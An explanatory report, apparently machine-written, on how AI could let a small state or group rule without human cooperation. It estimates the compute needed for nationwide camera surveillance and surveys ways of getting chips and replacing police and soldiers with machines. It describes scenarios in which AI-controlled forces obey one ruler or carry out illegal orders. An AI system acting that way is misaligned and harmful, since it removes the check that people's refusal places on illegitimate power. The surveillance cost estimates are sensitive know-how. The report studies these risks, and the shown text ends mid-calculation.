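# How independence from human cooperation relates to compute and capability share

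## What compute share, capability share and independence from human cooperation measure

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence (AI) means that a government, company or small group comes to control other people because of the AI systems it commands. One way to judge how close an actor is to that position is by its share, meaning how much of the world's computing power for AI it holds or how far its AI systems are ahead of its rivals'. Another is by its independence from human cooperation, which is its ability to keep ruling, earning or fighting when the people it now relies on refuse to help.

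An actor can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A state of five million people might hold well under 1% of the world's computing power for AI. If its government had handed most police work to cameras, drones and AI models that decide whom to stop, it could still keep order after most of the police had walked out. A company that owns a quarter of the world's computing power for AI still needs engineers to turn up, customers to pay and governments to let it operate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned roughly that share at the end of 2025. A share-based threshold, which starts scrutiny once an actor passes a set share, would catch the company and miss the state, while a test of independence might well do the reverse.

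### Compute share

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. An actor's compute share is its H100e divided by the world total.

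Both numbers in the division depend on choices about what to count. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, owned very little hardware and rented almost everything, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e of compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over those machines. Counting them would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

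The world total moves as well. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If the delay was one quarter, about 16 million were running; if it was two quarters, about 12 million were. Dividing each count of OpenAI's compute by each world total gives these shares:

| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
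|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | close to 0 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Rented and used | 1.74 million | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Rented and used, plus OpenAI models that Microsoft runs | 2.18 million | 11% | 14% | 18% |

OpenAI's share was therefore about zero, 18% or something in between, depending on what one wants to know. Share by ownership shows who can take the machines back, while share by use shows what an actor can currently train and run. The same chips can count towards the shares of two rivals. In 2026, for example, xAI, a developer that now belongs to SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre of about 300,000 H100e to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Those chips raise xAI's share by ownership and Anthropic's by use.

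Compute can also be counted by location, which matters because a government can seize a data centre on its territory or cut its power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and whatever they rent abroad. (The two Chinese figures come from different methods and periods, so they can't be compared closely.) The choice of unit also matters. Over one recent year, the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Two actors with equal H100e may therefore be able to run quite different amounts of AI.

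### Capability share

Capability share is how much of the strongest AI capability an actor has compared with its rivals. "Share" is a loose term, since capabilities do not add up to 100% and two actors can run the same model. In practice, one measures it as a lead in months or as exclusive access to a model.

Compute helps produce capability, but the developers with the most compute are not always the most capable. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up with the leading developers. Part of the reason is that Meta also used its chips to choose posts and advertisements, which by outside estimates took about half of the compute it split between frontier AI and recommendation in mid-2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about 1.58 million H100e, close to OpenAI's figure,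 but appeared to be behind both OpenAI and Anthropic at writing software autonomously. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names the leading Chinese laboratories as an example of developers that compete globally in capability with fewer resources. Developers can make up for a large shortage of hardware through research skill and the way they divide their chips between experiments and customers.

Capability, unlike compute, can also be copied. Some developers, such as China's DeepSeek, publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone with enough chips can then run them. A government that downloads such a model becomes much more capable without gaining a lead over others. The lack of a lead hardly matters if the government wants to automate a police force, because the model only has to be good enough for police work.

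### Why rulers have needed helpers

The idea behind the measure of independence is much older than AI. In about 1552, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why so many people obey a single tyrant. He observed that a ruler has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, and relies on his subjects to spy on and beat each other. La Boétie concluded that they don't need to attack the ruler, because if they stop supporting him, he will fall "like a great Colossus whose pedestal has been pulled away".

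Later in the essay he drew a narrower picture, in which five or six people close to the tyrant keep the country in bondage to him. They control six hundred others, who control six thousand more in provincial government and finance. This pyramid is a little hard to reconcile with the Colossus. If a few thousand people hold the ruler up, a peasant has very little effect by withdrawing his support, but a treasurer may have a large one. The pyramid is more useful for judging a particular ruler, because applying it means identifying the people he could not do without.

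The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the idea its best-known modern form in *On Violence* (1969). She distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which relies on implements. Even a tyrant "needs helpers in the business of violence". A government nearly always has better weapons than its subjects, but this superiority lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian revolution, the arms changed hands within hours. The one exception Arendt allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and could "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

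*Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an earlier version of the essay, discussed a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". It listed this among several new developments that foreshadowed a reversal in the relationship between small and great powers. The date was badly wrong, but the connection with small powers has held up better, because a small population is less of a handicap where force no longer depends on the number of soldiers.

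Neither Arendt nor La Boétie shows that refusal usually works. Arendt thought that Gandhi's nonviolent resistance would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany, and La Boétie said little about the danger to whoever refuses first. A ruler who needs helpers can do less if enough of them refuse. How often they refuse is a separate question, because a ruler may depend completely on people who never think of refusing.

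The same argument appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and is used to train them. It argues that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. This need acts as a "natural check", and advanced AI could remove it by doing the work of the people who might have refused. *Claude's Constitution* therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have required, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

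That would restore the possibility of refusal, with the model refusing instead of people. It protects people only where the models in use do refuse, and an actor that trains its own model or alters a downloaded one can omit or remove this disposition. Askell and colleagues also raise a separate concern about capability share, that advanced AI may give unprecedented military and economic superiority to those who control the most capable systems. They discuss this alongside the concern about lost cooperation and do not rank the two.

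### Independence, function by function

An actor is independent only of a particular group of people, for a given function and period. A government might manage for years without conscripts but only for a few hours without its electricity engineers. To judge an actor's independence, one has to identify the functions its power depends on, who could stop each function by refusing to cooperate, and how long the actor could carry on without them.

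| Function | Who could stop it by refusing | What decides how long the actor can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Taxpayers, workers, customers, lenders | The size of its reserves |
| Enforcement (watching people, deciding whom to act against, using or threatening force) | Police, soldiers, the technicians who service their machines | How long the machines run without repair |
| Administration | Clerks, judges, tax officials | How much of the work software already does |
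| Information | Informers, analysts, staff of telephone and internet companies | Who controls the cables, cameras and databases |
| Production of the AI itself | Researchers, chip makers, data-centre staff, the owners of rented compute | Whether it holds the model's weights and the chips to run them |

The period in the last row matters because some losses of cooperation take effect sooner than others. A developer can keep running its existing models for months after all its researchers resign, while its rivals improve theirs. Its models may stop the same day if the company that owns its data centres ends the contract.

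Each function has a blocking group: the smallest group of people whose refusal would stop it, given how fast the actor could replace them. Suppose the state of five million once had 20,000 police officers and needed at least 12,000 on duty to keep order. If 8,001 refused to work and training new officers took six months, the government could not fill the gap in time. After automation, 300 technicians maintain the cameras and drones, and at least 200 must work for repairs to keep up with breakdowns. Now 101 refusals are enough if they last until too many machines have failed, which takes about 90 days. If finding replacements would take six months, the technicians have a veto over the whole system. If a foreign contractor can fly in replacements within 30 days, the contractor holds that veto instead.

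Independence depends on more than the size of this group. Automation has removed the veto of a large body of ordinary people, but a hundred people can organise a refusal more easily than eight thousand can, which makes the automated state more fragile in one respect. However, the government can also choose 300 technicians for their loyalty, pay them very well and watch them closely, and it could hardly do that with 20,000 officers who have families in every district.

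### How small a share can suffice

Three quantities connect share with independence. Let C_i be the compute that actor i can use, C_world the world's total, and R_i the compute that automating a given function takes for the actor's own population. The actor's compute share is C_i / C_world. Whether it has enough compute to automate the function depends on a different ratio, C_i / R_i, which must be at least 1. Dividing both sides of C_i ≥ R_i by the world total gives the share that suffices:

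C_i / C_world ≥ R_i / C_world

The share of world compute that a state needs for a given function is R_i / C_world. R_i is smaller for a state with a small population, so a small state needs a smaller share than a large one for the same function. The required share also falls over time, because R_i falls and C_world grows.

The numerator falls as methods improve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses current and past prices for running AI models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and finds that the price of a given level of performance has dropped by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. A September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a steeper fall of 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute because chips get cheaper and sellers change their margins. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*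 puts the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar at 49%. Removing that gain leaves a fall of roughly 3- to 9-fold a year in the compute needed for a given result, if margins stayed about the same.

Meanwhile the denominator grows. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that automating the police work of the state of five million takes 100,000 H100e, one for every fifty inhabitants (the number is invented; only its movement matters here). Suppose also that R_i falls 3-fold a year, the slow end of the range, and that the world's stock of compute grows as fast as sales do:

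| | R_i (H100e) | C_world (H100e) | Share that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 16 million | 0.6% |
| After one year | 33,000 | 40 million | 0.08% |
| After two years | 11,000 | 100 million | 0.01% |

A fall in R_i makes automation easier directly, whereas growth in C_world does so only indirectly, by making chips easier to buy. The main effect of growth in C_world is to loosen any threshold set as a percentage of the world's compute, since one per cent is 160,000 H100e at the start of this example and a million two years later.

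All this holds for functions that need a fixed level of performance, but some functions are contests. A state whose drones must defeat a neighbour's drones, or whose networks must withstand a stronger model, needs more compute whenever its rival has more, so R_i rises with the rival's C. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has come from more costly models, so an actor that must keep up with the best may pay more even as the price of last year's performance falls sharply. Share is the better measure for contests. Policing an unarmed population looks closer to a fixed task, though it could become something of a contest if citizens had capable AI for evading cameras or organising in secret.

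### What compute cannot supply

Compute is necessary but never sufficient for automating a function with AI. The AI must also be able to do the work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough compute to run the equivalent of tens of millions of workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. For those tasks, C_i / R_i was already very large. For a task that no model can do, R_i has no finite value, so increasing C_i makes no difference.

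A model can decide whom to arrest, but the state needs drones, vehicles, sensors and locks to carry out such decisions, along with spare parts and electricity. Somebody has to supply each of these and can refuse to. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e drew on 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. At the same rate, 100,000 H100e would need about 110 megawatts, nearly as much as 90,000 American homes use.

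Roger Berkowitz made this point about Arendt's robot soldiers in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Amor Mundi, Hannah Arendt Center, 2013). People must build, program and maintain drones, so he concluded that "No tyrant is fully autonomous." But he added that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can, because programmers and electricians do not arrest or kill anyone. He offered no evidence for this. If he is right, the 101 technicians are a weaker check on their government than the 8,001 police officers were, even though the technicians could stop the system just as completely.

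## Automated surveillance of a whole country on a small share of the world's compute

Enforcement starts with watching people, which needs much less machinery than arresting them. Most countries already have the cameras, but nobody watches most of the footage. In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI models watch all of it. His estimate appeared in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

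### The cost of reading every camera

Patel puts the number of surveillance cameras in the United States at 100 million and supposes that a model looks at one still frame from each of them every ten seconds. A frame takes up about 1,000 tokens, the units in which models process text and images and in which sellers price their use. An open-weight model that can read images costs about 10 cents per million input tokens. The rest is multiplication:

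- 100 million cameras at one frame every ten seconds give 10 million frames a second.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, that makes 10 billion tokens a second.
- At 10 cents per million tokens, those cost $1,000 a second.
- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the bill is $31.5 billion a year.

This comes to $315 a year for each camera, or 86 cents a day. Patel rounds the total to about $30 billion, so his arithmetic is correct. The total leaves out cables, storage and the model's notes on each frame. If each note were 50 tokens long and output cost four times as much as input, the total would rise by a fifth. But a simple motion detector could discard the many frames in which nothing has changed, which might save far more than the notes cost.

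Human monitoring would not be feasible at this scale. A country of ten million people with about as many cameras per head as the United States would have 3 million cameras. If one person could watch ten screens, the government would need 300,000 people watching at any moment. To keep that up day and night with staff who work 40 hours a week, it would have to employ 1.26 million people, or about one inhabitant in eight.

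The same shortage of readers has limited the use of written records. American banks must report transactions that look suspicious to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, which receives about 4 million of these reports a year. Patrick McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that nobody reads 99.99% of them. If each report were 2,000 tokens long, a model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read a year's reports for $800.

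### From dollars to compute share

Patel's essay gives the cost only in dollars, so this report converts it into chips. At $1,000 a second, the cost is $3.6 million an hour. Renting one H100 on a long contract in early 2026 cost roughly $2 an hour, so that budget would rent 1.8 million H100s around the clock. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide at the end of 2025. Processing the images from every American surveillance camera would therefore have taken about 11% of the world's operating compute, slightly more than OpenAI was using in total.

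Rents have risen since. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% increase in the price of one-year H100 contracts, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. A higher rent makes the estimate smaller, because the calculation holds the price per token fixed and the same spending then rents fewer chips. At $2.74 the American system takes 1.3 million H100e, or 8%, and at $3.53 it takes 1 million, or 6%. The calculation also treats the whole token price as chip rent, so it overestimates the number of chips if the seller makes a profit and underestimates it if the seller makes a loss.

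The compute and cost required scale with the number of cameras. The country of ten million has 3 million cameras, which need 54,000 H100e, or 0.34% of the compute operating at the end of 2025, at a cost of about $950 million a year. The United States would need 33 times that share to watch each citizen as closely, because the required share grows with the population being watched.

Most of the cost of surveillance comes from video, and text costs far less to process. If every inhabitant speaks and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens, and the state already has all of it as text, a model could read it for about $10 million a year on roughly 560 H100e. Compute would then be a minor obstacle. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that a powerful AI reading a population's communications could draw up a complete list of everyone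 who disagrees with the government. He has in mind a much stronger model than the one in this calculation, one that could also break into the computers where the messages are stored.

### How far the result moves

The camera figure depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. This is how it changes for the country of ten million:

| Assumption | H100e needed | Share of 16 million operating |
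|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions, H100-hour at $2 | 54,000 | 0.34% |
| H100-hour at $2.74 | 39,000 | 0.25% |
| One frame a minute | 9,000 | 0.06% |
| One frame a second | 540,000 | 3.4% |
| A better model at $1 per million tokens | 540,000 | 3.4% |
| One frame a second and the better model | 5.4 million | 34% |
| Original assumptions after a tenfold fall in cost | 5,400 | 0.03% |

One frame every ten seconds is enough to record who stood at a street corner, but it will often miss a parcel changing hands. To record the exchange, a government would need at least ten times the compute. At one frame a second, the American system would need 18 million H100e, more than the whole world was running at the end of 2025.

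The number of chips needed can also be estimated from model size, without using prices. For each token, a model carries out about two operations per active parameter (some models use only some of their parameters, or weights, at a time). An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. If 30% of that is usable, one chip running a model with 10 billion active parameters processes 30,000 tokens a second. The country's cameras produce 300 million tokens a second, so processing them would take 10,000 H100e. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 100,000. The price-based estimate of 54,000 lies between the two and corresponds to a model with about 54 billion active parameters, which is probably more than describing a street scene requires.

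Patel expects a given level of ability to become ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the American bill to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year on average. The rate was 75-fold a year when a score was new and 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest, as one explanation, that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

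Reading a camera frame for 10 cents per million tokens is hardly a new ability, so the slower rate seems a better guide than the tenfold rate. After two years, the American bill would then be $1.4 billion instead of $300 million, and the small country's would be $43 million instead of $9.5 million. The difference matters little to the small country, which could afford either amount.

The number of chips needed falls more slowly than the bill, because part of any price cut comes from cheaper chips. The world's total compute is also growing, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a government that held 54,000 H100e and never bought another chip would fall from 0.34% of the world's compute to 0.1% within a year, but could still run the same surveillance. Governments may well spend the savings on more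 frames and better models, in which case their use of compute would not fall.

### Where a state without AI companies could get the chips

None of this requires a state to train a model. It needs chips, and a model that someone else has already trained.

The example country could buy the chips if the exporting government allows it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Gulf monarchy with roughly the same population, sought permission for years. In July 2026 the United States loosened its controls, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran. ServerNews, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports in *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) that the permission followed the UAE's active help in an American military campaign in the Middle East. Washington gave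 up its veto for a useful ally, and neither account suggests that the way the UAE governs its own residents decided the matter.

Smuggling is also possible. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz treats the gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, though trade records can disagree for other reasons. If servers cost $40,000 per H100e, $3 billion would buy 75,000 H100e, which is a small amount for China but more than the country of ten million needs.

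Renting takes less time. The advertised rents in the October sample came from 34 providers, so a customer refused by one could try others. The market is tight, though, and Epoch AI reports that hourly prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. An order for 54,000 chips would attract attention in such a market, but an order for the 560 H100e needed to read text would not.

The model is the easiest part to get. Patel bases his price on open-weight models, and he uses them to argue that AI companies could not prevent mass surveillance by refusing to help with it. He expects open models to match the best closed models of early 2027 by 2028 at the latest. A government could then run an open model that is "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". Open models can already do much harder things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight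 model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A state that ran an open model would still have a capability share near zero.

### Seizing data centres on its own soil

A government can also take chips that foreign companies have installed in its territory. Amodei ranks the actors he most fears would use AI to seize power or repress people. He puts non-democratic countries with large data centres third, after the Chinese Communist Party and democracies that are competitive in AI, and ahead of AI companies. These governments could in principle expropriate the data centres and use the AI in them for their own ends. He considers this a lesser danger than China because having the machines does not enable a country to develop better models. He thinks such data centres pose little risk unless they are very large, and that placing them abroad may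 help democracies compete with China, but he advises caution about very large sites in countries with weak legal protections.

That ranking fits domestic surveillance less well than it fits the risk of one country overpowering others, which depends on the best models and a great deal of compute. At the ratio of power to compute in OpenAI's data centres, the 54,000 H100e would draw about 60 megawatts, which is a modest site by 2026 standards. Amodei also makes the older point that autocrats need people to carry out their orders. For surveillance, an autocracy could stop needing most of those people long before its data centres were large enough to worry a rival.

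The Gulf projects are much larger than that. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, planned about 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Announced capacity often arrives late or never. But the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would power about 180,000 H100e, more than three times what a country of ten million needs for its cameras, and the full campus would power about 4.5 million. More projects may follow, because American companies are looking for sites abroad, and AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) describes how Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing to host them.

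Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the activities of companies headquartered in a country from foreign-owned activities on its territory, and note that neither establishes government control by itself. To take control of a foreign-owned data centre, the government would have to send people in, keep the technicians working and load its own model, because the owner would probably wipe or lock the one already there. It would also lose foreign investors. Seizing 54,000 chips would make little sense while the government could rent them from their owner. Seizure looks more likely after the owner has refused to rent them out or a foreign government has ordered it to stop.

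### What suppliers could still withhold

Suppliers can cut a state off from rented machines within hours, but they have much less control over chips it has already installed. Suppose exporting governments refuse all further sales and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. After three years, 39,000 of the 54,000 H100e would be left. If the compute needed for the same work falls threefold a year, at the slow end of current estimates, processing the camera footage would by then take only 2,000. The embargo would therefore not stop the surveillance, as long as someone keeps publishing better open-weight models and the government can download them.

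Other parts may be harder to do without than chips. A data centre can stop running if it lacks a transformer, a cooling pump or a network switch. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy and regulatory documents with a map of the AI supply chain and found that governments tend to name familiar end products such as large language models and overlook the materials, packaging and networking hardware that make them usable. An exporter that wants to keep some leverage over a customer might do better to focus on these inputs than on chips.

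Exporters seem unlikely to use such a hold for this purpose. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats compute as something that will shape the global balance of power, and in which democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. Washington seems to take a similar view. In November 2026 it deepened its cooperation on AI with Israel, the UAE and Qatar to blunt China's edge, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip race* (2026). A policy with that aim limits rivals' share of compute but gives exporters no reason to deny an ally a third of one per cent of the world's total.

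### Surveillance in use and the people it still needs

No country is known to run a system like the one in the camera estimate. The systems in use are narrower and pass their results to people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six of them: Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, the Dutch SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, Russia's Sfera, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about the residents of Xinjiang. They used procurement notices, audits, journalism and official statements to trace each system from conception to current use.

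Sania and colleagues' finding about the staff is perhaps the most important one for independence. Rules for these systems often rely on a person to check what the software proposes, and the study found that weak compliance by users nullified this oversight in democracies as well as autocracies. The comparison is qualitative and relies on public records of partly secret systems, so it can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that human checks may stop working well before people are removed from the process. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes is still employed and could in theory refuse.

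How many such people a national system would need depends mostly on how often it raises an alarm. The 3 million cameras produce 26 billion frames a day. If the model flags one frame in a million, that makes 26,000 alerts. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the government needs 540 reviewers on duty each day. If it sends two officers out for an hour after every alert, it needs another 6,500. And if the model flags one frame in 100,000, the number of officers rises to 65,000, which is more police than a country of ten million usually has. (All these rates are invented.)

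Better software should reduce the need for human reviewers sooner than the need for officers in the street. McKenzie observes that systems which used to pass doubtful cases to a person increasingly pass them to a smarter model, which may deal with them itself. By McKenzie's account, when the US government set up its system for reports from banks in about 1980, it could handle only about 100 complex prosecutions a year. A model that reads every report will find many more suspects, but it does not add courtrooms or prison guards.

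### Watching people does not make them obey

People who know that the state reads their messages may stop criticising it, even if no one is arrested. Sania and colleagues count this kind of intimidation among the recurring features of authoritarian rule. Software can also carry out some punishments, such as freezing a bank account or cancelling a permit. But people stay afraid only as long as they expect something worse to happen to those who keep criticising the state, and for that the government needs people or machines to use force.

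East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and even more informers in a country of 16 million. The government had plenty of information, but Patel recalls that it collapsed in 1989 after border guards at the Berlin Wall refused to shoot at people trying to cross. Cameras and language models could have replaced most of the Stasi's informers, though the government would still have needed guards who were willing to shoot.

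## A small state that replaces police and soldiers with machines

The East German border guards' refusal fits a wider pattern. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. It found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Success meant that the campaign reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome.

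They also recorded whether the security forces defected, meaning a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders, not just individual desertions. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success rather than failure were about 46 times as high where the forces defected. That would raise a campaign's chance of success from 20% to about 92%, leaving partial successes aside. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Among violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference.

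The ratio does not measure how much defections cause success. The data do not show which came first, and soldiers may change sides because a campaign already looks likely to win. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials can abandon a government while its security forces stay loyal, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A ruler who replaced every soldier with a machine would still have to worry about general strikes and disloyal civil servants.

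### How the army's refusal ended a government in Bangladesh

In July 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. The protests grew into a movement against Sheikh Hasina, who had ruled the country of 170 million for 15 years. Police and paramilitary forces shot at the crowds, and the government sent in the army on 20 July. The United Nations human rights office interviewed more than 230 victims and witnesses, and its report *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died.

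According to some of these witnesses, junior officers told the army chief at a large meeting on 3 August that they did not want to shoot at protesters. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports that the chief and his generals decided the next evening that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The chief then told Hasina's office. On 5 August, tens of thousands of people marched into the centre of the capital. The police killed many of them, but the army and the border guards largely let the marchers pass. Hasina fled to India the same day.

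The police never collectively refused orders, and in July soldiers had protected them while they shot at protesters. Hasina fell because the army, the last force she could call on, stood aside. Sakhawat Hossain, a retired brigadier, thought the army chief came under pressure because his troops were in the streets and could see what was happening. Machines that could stop one march might have been enough to keep Hasina in power that week, without replacing every police officer.

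### Armed forces that obey one person

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who attempts a coup today needs willing soldiers. *Claude's Constitution* makes a similar argument. But developers could train an AI-controlled force to obey a single person, who would then not have to earn or keep its loyalty.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is arming, without setting out to build a private army. The head of state, who is formally the commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, so a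 coup doesn't require automating the whole army. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even the people who had supported the coup.

This argument assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI that surpasses the best human experts. In April 2025, Forethought described such capabilities as far beyond those of existing systems. A small autocracy might need less advanced technology, because its ruler already holds office and mostly faces unarmed people. His machines have to control the streets rather than defeat a professional army's commanders. Forethought's separate concern about exclusive access to the strongest AI therefore matters less here.

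Amodei worries that with too few "fingers on the button", one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He does not want to rule out autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them for defence, but he suggests closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. In many autocracies, no other branch is independent enough to do this, so the number of people who must cooperate would depend on how many are still needed to keep the machines running.

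### The chain of enforcement in late 2026

Enforcement is a chain of tasks, and machines have advanced much further in some of them than in others:

| Task | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Read camera images, number plates and messages | Check alerts |
| Decide | Rank suspects and propose whom to act against | Approve the proposals, issue warrants, hold trials |
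| Arrest or use force | Patrol and fire under remote control | Steer, choose when to fire, enter buildings, make arrests |
| Detain | Lock doors, watch cells, track people under house arrest | Guard, feed and treat prisoners |
| Supply | Carry loads over the last few kilometres | Load the machines, run depots, drive the rest of the way |
| Repair | Report some faults | Nearly all repairs |

The best evidence on force, supply and repair comes from Ukraine, a democracy that uses machines against an invading army. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reports that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, with drones, ground robots, sensors and minefields doing much of what infantry used to do. Ukraine turned to machines partly because people would not serve. In January 2026 its defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without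 leave and some 2 million men were evading mobilisation. A less democratic government could respond in the same way to refusals by its own police.

People still operate the machines that use force. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes soldiers at screens who steer armed ground robots with hand-held controllers. Their corps wanted to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year. At least two Russian soldiers had surrendered to the unit's robots. But the robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones won when Ukraine attacked with 28 armed robots and no soldiers.

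Driving is easier to automate. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Its crew had scanned the route beforehand and watched for mines and drones while it drove, so the software took over only the steering.

Demonstrators rarely destroy drones, which makes policing easier to automate than war. But arrests require entering homes, searching people and taking them away alive, all of which robots do badly. Police in Dallas killed a gunman with a remote-controlled robot in 2016, but police forces mostly use robots to patrol, carry cameras and inspect suspicious objects. With today's machines and few officers, a government would find it easier to shoot into a crowd than to arrest the organisers.

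Supply work has shifted to machines fastest. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that supply and evacuation missions by ground robots rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, by the Defence Ministry's count. One battalion commander said robots handled about 80% of his corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*. These figures cover the dangerous last stretch, and people still bring the goods that far. The robots also sometimes need help from strangers. Mukhina's *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (2026) describes two local cyclists pulling a robot free with a rope. Residents who hated the robot's owner would probably have left it there.

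### How many people the machines would still need

The state of five million from the earlier example once had 20,000 police officers. Suppose it keeps 1,000 armed machines on duty day and night. A week has 168 hours and an operator works 40 of them, so keeping one operator on duty at all times takes 4.2 people. The state must employ 4,200 operators if every machine needs its own, but 42 are enough if one operator can supervise 100 machines.

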